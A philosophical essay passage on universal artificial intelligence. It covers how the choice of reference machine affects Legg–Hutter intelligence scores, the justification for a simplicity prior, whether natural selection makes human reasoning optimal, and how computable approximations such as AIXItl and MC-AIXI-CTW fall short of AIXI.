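For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which all policies tie. Suppose there are two actions, left and right. Every program on this machine starts with a list of instructions, one for each action the agent will take, to keep the action or swap it for the other. All the lists are equally long and therefore have equal weight, so going left earns exactly as much reward on average as going right. Humans are therefore optimal on this machine, as is an agent that chooses its actions at random.

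An older theorem shows that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever the reference machine, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent has this property, so it doesn't set AIXI apart. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads both of them to that situation, then rewards one forever and punishes the other. So no agent outranks another on every machine.

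### Why simplicity should count

Even with a sensible machine, we would still need a reason to give simple environments more weight. Part of the reason is that the weights must have a finite total, so they have to shrink towards zero as the list of environments goes on. But this is a weak constraint, because someone could still give 90 per cent of the weight to a single environment with a million-bit description and share the rest among the others.

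Legg and Hutter's main reason is that using Occam's razor is intelligent, so a measure of intelligence should reward it. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note. After twelve rounds any sensible player says yes, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure that gives the sensible player the better score on average, even though the less intelligent player sometimes gets lucky.

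Most people would agree with Legg and Hutter about the two players. But their evidence that using Occam's razor is intelligent includes the way IQ tests are marked, so a human standard enters the theory. Hibbard also objects that Occam's razor favours short answers, whereas the programs in the measure are questions. Long programs pose harder questions and arguably deserve more weight. Legg and Hutter reply that the agent has to guess which environment it is in, and simple guesses succeed on average only if simple environments carry more weight. That is true, but it means that the razor works in this test because the test's designers chose weights that make it work.

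A theorem shows that Solomonoff's method eventually predicts any computable sequence correctly. The method also favours sequences with short descriptions, but Sterkenburg doubts that this preference explains its success, so the theorem may not give the preference the independent support it appears to. The proof needs only that every computable hypothesis starts with some positive weight. If a predictor loses −log₂ p bits when an event it gave probability p occurs, then starting a hypothesis at a weight of 1/1024 adds at most 10 bits to the total loss over the entire future, compared with being certain of that hypothesis from the start. A weighting that initially favoured complicated hypotheses would have the same kind of guarantee, though it might take much longer to predict well in a simple world.

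In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. They complain that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also ask why anyone should pick one hypothesis when several fit the evidence, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They observe that simplicity and complexity exist side by side at every level of nature, from particles to galaxies and from molecules to mammals.

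Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's theory. Kolmogorov complexity is precise once we choose a reference machine, and AIXI keeps every hypothesis that fits the data instead of picking one. The point about galaxies and mammals is also weak. A short program can produce very intricate results, so a universe that contains them may still have a short description if its laws are simple. But Dominitz and Manski are right to question the foundation, because neither the arithmetic nor Solomonoff's theorem shows that simple environments are more probable. Their complaint about vagueness also applies to the choice of reference machine.

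People may also have inherited the preference for simplicity. The laws of nature have stayed the same for as long as there has been life, so what worked for an animal's parents usually worked for the animal, and animals that expected old patterns to continue did well. Much later, people noticed that theories with a few constant laws made good predictions, named the preference Occam's razor, and then wrote it into an equation. On this account, a theory that is supposed to be universal includes a preference that evolved in one unusually orderly universe.

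If brains acquired the habit because it worked, it is probably a good habit to have in this universe. But that origin is one more reason not to count people's agreement with the theory about simplicity as evidence that they satisfy the theory. The measure also covers other computable universes, and the habit's success in this one doesn't show that it would work in those.

### Proposed repairs

Legg and Hutter suggest considering only simple machines, and expect the choice among them to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness (2011) tested this suggestion in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated environments from random programs in a tiny language with eight basic symbols, then ran several learning programs in those environments. The crudest learner tracked the average payoff of each action, and the most advanced was a practical approximation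 of AIXI. In the longest trials the learners finished in the expected order. Changing details of the machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape, made no qualitative difference. This is encouraging, but the study covered only variations on one machine, as Legg and Veness acknowledge, and it did not test humans.

A definition of a natural machine would help. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to derive one from how easily universal machines can imitate each other, but the method required a stable distribution over machines, which doesn't exist. They also consider accepting only machines with short translators to and from some trusted machine, but this just moves the choice to the trusted machine. This rule also wouldn't exclude much. When the vindictive world has a hundred times the weight of the normal ones, running ordinary programs on the rigged machine takes only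 7 extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to include the favoured policy, but a policy such as "always do nothing" is short.

Researchers could agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", a choice that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. A shared machine would make scores comparable, but it would not show that the scores rank agents correctly.

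A stricter policy is to believe only what holds on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as standard practice in the mathematics of complexity. The policy works well for theorems about prediction, but it cannot rank agents, because no agent outranks another on every machine.

Others would change the agent or the theory. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores more than AIXI does, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever reference machine is used. But Leike and Hutter point out that it has to take actions that are probably disastrous by its own estimates, and that an agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap where it is no longer possible to do better. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* replaces simplicity with "weakness", a preference for whichever rule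 that fits the examples leaves the most possibilities open. Weakness is provably the best guide if all tasks are equally likely, but someone still has to choose the vocabulary that defines the tasks and justify treating them as equally likely.

### Calibrating the machine on humans

Someone has to choose the reference machine, but choosing it so that AIXI matches human behaviour makes the match meaningless. Leike and Hutter prove that, if an agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a machine on which it is the only optimal one. So there is a machine on which AIXI would do exactly what a particular person does, mistakes included. For the same reason, the complaint that humans do not behave as AIXI recommends is incomplete until the critic names a machine.

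Calibrating the machine on the world humans live in is more reasonable. Legg and Veness mention that a complex machine could make each challenge about as likely as it is in reality, but they chose a simple one because complex machines are much harder to build. Hibbard recommends writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world. He also recommends setting a minimum program length so that no single environment dominates. Humans could still do badly on such a measure, for example because the world contains a lot of arithmetic. But it would no longer measure success in all computable environments, which was the basis for the theory's claim to be free of human bias.

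*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) calibrates a test on human culture by using language models as reference machines. The length of a description is its total surprisal under the model, in bits. For example, one sequence begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is a short description for a model trained on human writing, while a bare Turing machine would need a program containing the geography. The difficulty of a question combines both the length of the shortest hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence and the time the model takes to continue it.

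These difficulties predicted well which questions twelve language models would get wrong, with a correlation of −0.79. The choice of reference machine still affected the ranking. With Qwen3-14B as the machine, Claude Haiku 4.5's estimated success rate fell below a third at 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's at 94. With Phi-4, a model of the same size, the order reversed, with Haiku's rate falling below a third at 97 bits and Flash-Lite's at 125. Each machine certified a somewhat different set of questions, 51 for Qwen3-14B and 38 for Phi-4, and some of the difference may be noise. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the test favours English and Western culture, and suggests changing the models for other cultures. A person who knew no European geography would find the sequence of countries hard for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

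Calibrating on a few human cases meets the criterion for a harmless circle if it leaves enough comparisons that could go wrong. Suppose a researcher tries 1,024 machines, looking for one that gets ten independent comparisons right. Even if their rankings are no better than coin tosses, one machine on average will pass by luck, so passing is no evidence that a machine ranks well. If the researcher then keeps that machine and it gets twenty new comparisons right, luck is a poor explanation, because the chance of guessing all twenty is about one in a million. The researcher could then use the measure to estimate how far humans fall short of the best possible score, and whether an unfamiliar agent scores higher than they do.

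## Whether evolution makes human thinking optimal

Natural selection seems to offer a reason to trust the human benchmark that depends neither on human intuitions nor on anyone's choice of reference machine. For millions of years, ancestors who thought badly presumably left fewer descendants than ancestors who thought well, so the ways of thinking that remain should be close to the best possible. If that is right, a theory that clashes with human thinking is probably mistaken. The argument runs as follows:

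1. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants.
2. Organisms leave more descendants if they make better decisions.
3. Organisms make better decisions if they draw better conclusions from their evidence.
4. The environments of our ancestors resembled the full range of environments that a general intelligence should be able to handle.
5. So selection has made human thinking close to optimal in general.

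The first line is little more than a definition of natural selection. The next three are open to doubt, and the conclusion depends on all three.

### What a better brain costs

A brain that makes better decisions may still not improve an animal's survival and reproduction overall. Klotz (2026) notes in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Research on other animals has found that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates, but that large-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

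Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that a dangerous environment lowers the value of intelligence, since an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. If a mutation improves an animal's decisions enough to increase its number of offspring by 4 per cent, but feeding the larger brain reduces that number by 6 per cent, selection will tend to remove the mutation.

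Selection also works only with the variants that happen to arise, and each has to do well enough in its own generation. If a better design would take ten changes and the first is harmful, the design may never appear. The philosopher Richard Feldman similarly argues that even if rational strategies would be an advantage, it does not follow that people use them.

### When a good choice ends the lineage

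Selection may favour a decision that is poor for the individual who makes it. Suppose an animal lives for one year and has to nest at site A or site B. In 70 per cent of years, every animal at A has three offspring and every animal at B has none. In the other 30 per cent, the results are reversed, and nobody can predict which kind of year is coming. An animal at A can expect 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 offspring and an animal at B only 0.9, so an individual that wants as many offspring as possible should choose A.

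But a lineage whose members all choose A will die out in the first bad year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Yet the expected number of descendants per founder after ten years is 2.1¹⁰, or about 1,668. This average combines a 97 per cent chance of none with a 3 per cent chance of 59,049.

If each member of a large lineage chooses A with a probability of 70 per cent, some will be at the right site every year. The lineage multiplies by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 in a good year for A and by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 in a good year for B. Growth compounds from year to year, so the lineage's long-run growth factor is 2.1^0.7 × 0.9^0.3, or about 1.63 per generation.

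| Share choosing A | Growth when A is right | Growth when B is right | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | 0 (extinction) |

The best share in this example always equals the probability that A is right, which is why biologists call the strategy probability matching. They also call it bet hedging.

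A person who brought this habit to the earlier game with the lights would be right less often than one who always guessed left. The habit has no benefit there, because a wrong guess doesn't wipe out the points already won. Whether or not this is why people mix their guesses, selection can produce a habit that is excellent for the growth of a lineage but bad for a person with a different goal.

The result also depends on animals that make the same choice succeeding or failing together. If each animal's luck is independent, about 70 per cent of the animals at A will succeed every year. A lineage that always chooses A then grows 2.1-fold a year and soon outnumbers one that splits 70/30, which grows 0.7 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.74-fold. An observer who knew only that selection had shaped an animal could therefore not predict which of the two strategies it would use.

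### Bayesian behaviour without Bayesian reasoning

Lo and Zhang (2021), in *The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory*, use a more general version of this model to explain how Bayesian inference might have evolved. A Bayesian changes the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence. In the model, each animal makes a single choice between two actions, reproduces without a partner, passes its behaviour on unchanged and dies. A behaviour is a rule f that turns the available information S into a probability of choosing the first action. In a stationary environment, meaning one whose statistical pattern stays the same over time, the behaviour that takes over is the one that maximises

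E[log(f(S) · x_a + (1 − f(S)) · x_b)],

where x_a and x_b are the numbers of offspring that the two actions produce, and E is the average over everything that might happen.

To maximise this quantity, a behaviour has to use the probabilities that apply given the available information. Suppose that after a wet year, site A is the right choice 90 per cent of the time. The winning lineage will send 90 per cent of its members there after such a year, as a Bayesian who wanted the lineage to grow would recommend, but none of the animals has to calculate anything. Lo and Zhang claim only that the behaviour looks like Bayesian inference. They add that it tracks what matters for reproduction, which may differ from the true state of the world.

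They also point out that selection follows the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule. A behaviour's new share of the population is its old share multiplied by its growth and divided by the average growth. If half of a population splits 70/30 in favour of A and the other half splits 50/50, a good year for A multiplies the two halves by 2.1 and 1.5, so the first half's share rises to 2.1/3.6, or about 58 per cent. A Bayesian's confidence in a hypothesis changes in the same way when the evidence favours it by 2.1 to 1.5. In selection, however, the population changes without any animal in it needing to learn anything.

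Forgetting can also be an advantage in the model. In one environment, the probability that the first site is right alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 every ten generations. If the right choice yields three offspring, a lineage that ignores the past can do no better than split evenly and grow 1.5-fold per generation. One that tracks the current season and splits 80/20 would grow about 1.82-fold. A lineage that averaged over its entire history would estimate the probability at about a half and lose this advantage. In simulations of 30,000 generations with less regular changes, Lo and Zhang found that the best behaviour usually relied on only one or two past observations. A short memory can therefore help even if storing more carries no penalty. When observations do carry a penalty, using few of them can be best if each is nearly worthless or nearly conclusive.

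These results support the second and third lines of the evolutionary argument more rigorously than the usual appeal to survival of the fittest. But the model assumes that selection can choose from every possible rule, when a good rule may never arise. It also covers only one choice between two actions, and makes strong assumptions about inheritance and luck. A rule that evolved for choosing nesting sites doesn't tell a lineage how to make other decisions. Lo and Zhang suggest testing the model on fruit flies by letting them lay eggs in two places and changing which eggs survive.

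### Cautious rats and true beliefs

Of the argument's parts, philosophers have most discussed whether good decisions need good inference. Stich pieces together a version of the argument from hints in Dennett's work. In this version, selection favours ways of reasoning that generally produce true beliefs, because organisms with true beliefs cope better with their environment. Such reasoning is rational, so selection favours rational reasoning, and psychologists who think they have found widespread irrationality must have misread their results.

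Stich rejects the claim about true beliefs, and his main example is a set of experiments by John Garcia. Rats ate or drank something with a distinctive flavour, then received enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode they strongly avoided the flavour. Other laboratories got the same result when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage or food pellets of a distinctive size.

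The rats behaved as though the food had poisoned them, but it had not. Stich suspects that most aversions of this kind are mistaken in the wild too, since many illnesses come from viruses and bacteria that do not spread through distinctively flavoured food. He has no figures, but his argument doesn't depend on them. Biologists would not be puzzled if most of these aversions were mistaken, because a rule that is usually wrong can still be right in the cases that matter most.

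Suppose that when a rat gets sick after eating a new food, there is a one in ten chance that the food caused the illness. The rat loses 1 unit of reproductive success if it gives up a harmless food, and 50 if it eats a poisonous one again. On average, it loses 0.9 units by avoiding the food and 5 by eating it again, so it should avoid the food even though the food is harmless nine times in ten.

This counts heavily against the claim that selection favours mostly true beliefs, but much less against the claim that it favours good decisions. A rat that correctly put the chance of poison at 10 per cent would also avoid the food, and so would AIXI if it made the same estimate and its rewards matched these losses. Universal artificial intelligence is a theory of action, so it gives no reason to fault the rat for avoiding the food.

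Accurate beliefs become more valuable when circumstances change. Suppose food becomes so scarce that a rat loses 10 units by giving up a harmless meal. It then loses 9 units on average by avoiding the food, but still only 5 by eating it. A rat that knows the odds will now eat, while one with a fixed aversion will go hungry. I think this is the right place to look for a defence of the third line.

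An animal with many goals and a changing environment can't have a separate built-in bias for every situation, so it does better with beliefs it can use in any of them. The philosopher Barry Loewer also defends the practical value of true beliefs against Stich, using decision theory to argue that seeking them is a rational policy, other things being equal.

In *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, Boudry and Vlerick defend the link between selection and truth against the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who argues that if blind evolution produced our minds, we have no reason to trust them about anything. One of their objections is that Plantinga conflates common-sense beliefs with scientific ones. Selection could easily have made people reliable about rivers and predators without making them reliable about quantum physics. That reliability is enough to resist Plantinga's scepticism, but using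 human intelligence as the benchmark for a theory of general intelligence requires human inference to be close to optimal on every subject.

Nanay takes the middle position that selection favours correct representations when they directly guide action. A monkey that misjudges the distance to a branch will fall, but a person can be wrong about the stars for a lifetime without harm. Dennett later accepted that some false beliefs are adaptive. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, he and McKay argue that selection has favoured positive illusions, such as an inflated opinion of one's own abilities, for their own effects. Feldman thinks that some of Stich's criticisms rest on doubtful readings of psychological experiments, but agrees that selection need not favour mainly reliable ways of forming beliefs.

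### Adaptation as the standard

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, would change the standard instead. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, they say that a system has "dedicated intelligence" if it is well designed for solving a particular set of adaptive problems, which are recurring problems that affected whether an animal's ancestors reproduced. Desert ants, for example, wander far in search of food and then return to the nest in a straight line by keeping track of the distances and directions they have travelled.

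Cosmides and Tooby extend this idea to rationality. They argue that something is rational only in relation to a goal, and that mathematicians and scientists developed logic and probability theory for goals that had no part in shaping the brain. On their view, a mental mechanism is rational if it is well engineered for the problem that selected for it. Human colour vision is a good mechanism even though it fails under sodium street lamps, because our ancestors had no street lamps.

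Some evolutionary psychologists think many reasoning experiments test people under conditions that human minds did not evolve to handle. Papineau describes a typical example in *The Evolution of Knowledge*. A cancer affects 1 per cent of people like you. A test detects every case, but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of people without the disease. If you test positive, the chance that you have the cancer is only about 9 per cent, and most people get this wrong. They do much better when the problem is stated in counts. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the cancer and test positive, and 99 of the other 990 also test positive, so 10 of the 109 people with positive results have the cancer. Cosmides and Tooby explain the difference by saying that our ancestors encountered events one at a time and could count them, but never encountered percentages.

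Their best-known evidence comes from Wason's selection task, the problem about circles on cards that nearly all the students failed. Stich reports that 22 of 24 people solved a version about envelopes, with the rule that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, by choosing to check the sealed envelope and the one with a cheaper stamp. Because familiarity with postal rules might explain this, Cosmides made up unfamiliar rules about imaginary tribes. Most people still solved the problem if breaking the rule meant taking a benefit without meeting its requirement, but far fewer did if the rule described what people do. When she reversed the rule, so that logic called for different cards, most people still chose the cards that would expose a cheat. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats.

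One objection is that the two versions are different tasks. A student with the circles has to find out whether a rule is true, but a postal clerk takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it. Better performance at the second task does not necessarily mean that people have a special mechanism for detecting cheating. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto also showed in 1995 that most people could solve versions that had nothing to do with cheating, if the wording drew attention to the cases that would break the rule. Whichever explanation is right, people who can solve a problem only with certain wording or subject matter do not have a general command of its logic.

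The new standard also risks making the argument circular. Stich warns against defining a rational strategy as one that selection favours, because the claim that selection makes people rational would then be true by definition. The definition would also miss the point of the experiments, which aim to show that people violate logic and probability theory, whatever the evolutionary history of their habits. Cosmides and Tooby partly avoid the circularity. They first work out what a good solution to an ancestral problem would look like, then test whether people have it, and the test could show that they don't.

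Their standard still measures the wrong thing for the human benchmark, because a mechanism that was well designed to help our ancestors reproduce may be bad at finding out what is true or achieving what a person wants. Papineau's simpler alternative is that a way of reasoning is rational to the extent that it leads to true beliefs. By that standard, people can be irrational even if their habits of reasoning are excellent adaptations.

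### General ability from a narrow environment

Stich also describes a toad that learns from one bad experience never to eat a certain noxious millipede. The same toad will keep swallowing BBs (air-gun pellets) rolled past it until it is too heavy to leap away from danger. Its habits work well on the things toads usually meet. Stich thinks people overextend their habits in the same way, for example by expecting great events to have great causes. Modern science and society are full of problems that no one faced while the brain was evolving.

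Humans have nevertheless learned to live in deserts and tundra and to do mathematics, so selection in a fairly narrow environment produced broad ability. In a discussion of the research agenda she published in 2018, Kosoy asked why intelligent agents outcompete agents that run on instinct, and why evolution could develop general intelligence in such a restricted setting. She thought both facts were easier to explain if intelligence works in all or most environments than if it works well only on average over a very broad collection of them.

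Another participant saw no puzzle, and considered an agent like AIXI, but practical enough to exist, whose initial assumptions evolution can adjust. If some simple set of assumptions works well in this world, evolution may arrive at it, because many sets get tested and many simple ones are available. The resulting animal would do well in this world but not necessarily in others.

Kosoy replied that it can't be a coincidence that intelligence works in this world. Agents with simple assumptions often do badly in particular worlds because of what she called "Bayesian paranoia". An agent that thinks lifting its left arm may send it to hell will never lift the arm, so it will never find out that it was wrong. The vindictive world that Leike and Hutter constructed traps AIXI in a similar way. Kosoy suspected that rationality includes some optimism. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical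 reactions did not know enough physics to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to learn.

The other participant then granted part of her point. Evolution explains why animals have assumptions that suit this world. It does not explain why any simple set of assumptions suits this world, and the theory of Bayesian inference can't prove that one must. The participant preferred to assume something like uniform physical laws across space and time, which would let thinking generalise. The participant also doubted that the world is generally safe for experimenters. Avoiding the damage done by chlorofluorocarbons, for instance, took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone.

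On either view, selection gives humans assumptions that suit a world with stable laws, and the preference for simplicity may be one of them. This helps explain how brains that evolved on the savannah can do physics, since the laws that physicists study also held there. The fourth line of the evolutionary argument is therefore plausible for environments with those laws, but unsupported for the other environments included in the measure of universal intelligence.

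Cosmides and Tooby also find general ability puzzling. They distinguish dedicated intelligence from "improvisational intelligence", the ability to solve new problems by exploiting temporary or local conditions, and think improvisational intelligence is hard to evolve. They suggest that humans acquired it by combining many specialised programs with a system that tracks where and when each piece of information holds. Without that system, someone who learned that a water hole was dry in August might avoid it all year. If this account is right, general ability is built from parts that evolved for particular jobs, so there is little reason to expect the whole to be near optimal.

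Papineau argues that the human ability to form accurate beliefs on many subjects is a by-product of two other abilities, understanding minds and working out means to ends. Someone who can plan and knows that beliefs can be false can try to form true ones by checking, measuring or asking an expert. This would explain how people who fail simple reasoning tests could send a man to the moon. Papineau adds that selection may later have encouraged the search for truth directly. But if deliberate methods account for most of our accuracy, the success of science is weak evidence that selection perfected our untutored reasoning.

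### What any observer would find

Klotz argues that people are biased judges of how well evolution has done because, as generally intelligent products of it, they choose measures of success that favor general intelligence, such as technology and control of the environment. They then conclude that general intelligence is the key to success. As a more neutral measure, Klotz proposes how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and the animals that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and unfussy about food rather than clever.

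The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it compares a whole group of species with a single one. Human ancestors have also survived for 450 million years, though they looked very different for most of that time. Persistence is no better a measure of intelligence than number of offspring, which would rank bacteria first. But Klotz is right that evolutionary success and intelligence need not occur together, and the evolutionary argument treats success as evidence of intelligence.

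Shulman and Bostrom point out that every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Because of this bias, the existence of humans may be weak evidence of how strongly selection pushes towards intelligence. This may weaken the argument, made by some philosophers and technologists, that intelligence can't be very hard to produce because blind evolution produced it, and that engineers should therefore manage it too.

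Exactly how little depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 per cent would be after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. A second approach adds the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels that advantage, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

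The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because more observers like us would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that it does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, which many people will find hard to accept. With the self-sampling assumption alone, evidence about how easily intelligence evolves has to come from facts that observers would not necessarily find.

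Octopuses, crows and elephants provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Humans could have existed even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so octopus intelligence is evidence that such abilities are not extraordinarily hard to evolve from a simple nervous system. It doesn't show that it was easy to evolve the first nervous systems or to get from octopus-level to human-level intelligence.

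The timing of evolution also gives evidence about how many improbable steps intelligence required. Suppose it required several steps in order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth remains habitable. On planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be spread out over the whole habitable period. If that period is 5.5 billion years for the Earth and humans appeared with 1.1 billion left, they appeared 80 per cent of the way through. With seven such steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would finish that early. With a hundred, the figure would be about two in ten billion. Under this model, then, a few very lucky steps are plausible but hundreds are not. It is also unlikely that more than one occurred in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

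Shulman and Bostrom conclude that these selection effects weaken but do not destroy the case that intelligence evolves easily. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, concludes from this that even familiar arguments from evolution need careful handling.

The same caution applies to the claim that human thinking is optimal. A species can ask how its intelligence evolved without having optimal intelligence. One that was only just intelligent enough to ask would look back on the same long history of successful ancestors as one whose thinking could hardly be improved.

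## When an approximation solves a different problem

Nobody who understands AIXI's definition thinks that a person could compute it. Someone who accepts this, and accepts that human thinking is not optimal, can still say that people approximate the ideal, as a cheap watch approximates the correct time. This claim is hard to refute as it stands, because almost anything resembles almost anything else in some respect. A watchmaker can say how many seconds a day the watch gains or loses. Anyone who says that humans approximate AIXI, or an ideal Bayesian, should likewise specify what is close to what, and on which problems.

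### Ways of being close

Suppose a car won't start. The battery, a cable and the fuel pump may each be faulty or sound, so there are eight possible explanations. The most probable, at 0.31, is that the battery and the cable are faulty and the pump is sound. The next, at 0.30, is that only the pump is faulty. The other six add up to 0.39, and none exceeds 0.10.

A mechanic who blames only the pump has an explanation about 97 per cent as probable as the best one, which is that the battery and cable are faulty. But the two explanations disagree about all three parts, so the mechanic would order a pump instead of a battery and a cable. A mechanic who blames only the battery agrees with the best explanation about two of the three parts, but if the battery-only explanation has a probability of 0.05, it is about a sixth as probable as the best one.

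*Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Kwisthout and van Rooij) distinguishes closeness in value, which the pump explanation has, from closeness in structure, or content, which the battery explanation has. It also describes procedures that will probably find the best explanation but, when they don't, guarantee nothing about the answer they give. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) adds closeness in rank, which requires the answer to be among the best m explanations for some fixed m.

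Other procedures are certain to find the best explanation only if they run for ever. Some of these move at random from one explanation to another, spending more time on the more probable ones. Kwisthout points out that if such a procedure is stopped after a set time, its best answer so far may or may not be right. The chance that it is right depends on the problem. If a procedure draws explanations at random according to their probabilities and returns the one drawn most often, it needs about 16,500 draws for a 95 per cent chance of ranking an explanation with probability 0.31 above one with probability 0.30. If the best explanation had a probability of 0.9, the majority of five draws would be right 99 per cent of the time.

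An agent can also act much as AIXI would and still earn far less reward. In Hutter's example of heaven and hell, an agent that copies AIXI in everything except its first action may lose a lifetime's reward. For a theory of action, the relevant measure is how close an agent comes to AIXI's reward, so a defender who shows only that people often do what AIXI would do has not yet shown that they do nearly as well.

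### AIXI on a budget

Hutter designed a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most time t per cycle. These programs are policies, not hypotheses about the world. Each proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will earn. In each cycle, AIXItl runs the programs and performs the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. A program with wildly inflated estimates would always be chosen, so AIXItl starts by searching for mathematical proofs that a program never overestimates its reward, and discards any program for which it finds no proof within a set length.

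The time this takes per cycle is proportional to t × 2^l. If each program runs for a millisecond, a limit of 40 bits means waiting about 35 years for each action, and a limit of 100 bits about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. The initial search for proofs also takes time exponential in the length of the proofs.

Hutter proved that, by these provable estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that can be shown, by a short enough proof, never to overestimate its own performance. Like the theorem about Smith's optimal learner, this guarantees performance only relative to rivals. It excludes programs that perform superbly for reasons nobody can prove, and it doesn't establish how far the best 100-bit policy falls short of AIXI. It also doesn't help much with the claim about humans, since a brain can't run 2¹⁰⁰ programs any more than it can run AIXI.

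In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published a version of AIXI that can run on an ordinary computer. Its name, MC-AIXI-CTW, refers to the two replacements it makes. CTW stands for context-tree weighting, a data-compression technique that replaces the sum over all computable environments. A context tree predicts the next bit of experience from the bits just before it. For example, one tree gives the next bit a 90 per cent chance of being 1 if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, the tree also uses the bit before that, and the chance is 50 per cent if that earlier bit was 1 and 20 per cent if it was 0.

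The designer sets the maximum depth, which is the number of past bits a tree can use. There are 2 possible tree shapes up to depth 1, and each additional level squares the count and adds one, so there are 458,330 up to depth 5. Context-tree weighting averages the predictions of all these trees, giving simpler ones more weight, but it updates only about one number per level for each new bit. MC stands for Monte Carlo, which here means that the agent simulates a sample of futures instead of evaluating every possible plan, and runs more simulations of the actions that look promising.

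The agent started each game without knowing the rules. In rock-paper-scissors, it faced an opponent that always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper once. A win scores one point and a loss minus one. The scissors rounds average zero points, but a third of them lose to rock, and paper is then certain to win the next round. This strategy averages a quarter of a point per round, and the agent came close to that. It also learned near-optimal play in noughts and crosses against a random opponent and in a three-card poker game. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of its surroundings, it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. These were good results for one general program in 2011, but other programs have long since surpassed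 them.

Some of AIXI's guarantees still hold if one of the trees correctly describes the world. For the tree above, which has three cases, the agent loses at most 5 bits from not knowing the shape and, over 3,000 observations, about 18 bits from not knowing the three probabilities. The total loss is at most 23 bits compared with a predictor that knew the tree from the start, or less than a hundredth of a bit per observation. As the number of simulations grows, the planner is guaranteed to converge on the action that is best according to the model.

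These guarantees don't hold for other worlds. A short program generates the binary digits of π, so Solomonoff's method eventually predicts them perfectly. But the digits look like coin tosses to an agent that looks back a fixed number of bits, no matter how much experience it has.

### Why no usable version is universal

The case for AIXI as the standard for general intelligence depends on the fact that it considers every computable world. MC-AIXI-CTW becomes usable by assuming that a context tree of limited depth can model the world, which makes it a versatile specialist. Its success at noughts and crosses is good evidence that context trees and simulated planning work, but little evidence that optimality over all computable worlds contributed to that success.

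A cleverer design could cover far more worlds than MC-AIXI-CTW does, but no computable design could cover all of them. Given any computable method that assigns probabilities to the next digit of a binary sequence, we can write a program that runs the method and always outputs whichever digit has the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The output is computable because the method is, yet the method never gives the correct digit a probability above a half, so it loses at least one bit on every digit. Solomonoff's method would eventually predict this sequence, which it can do only because it is not computable.

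*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that defenders of Solomonoff's method cannot simply combine two of their replies. The first is that the choice of reference machine matters less as evidence accumulates. The second is that people can use computable approximations in place of the uncomputable ideal. But approximations that start from different machines need not come to agree as evidence accumulates.

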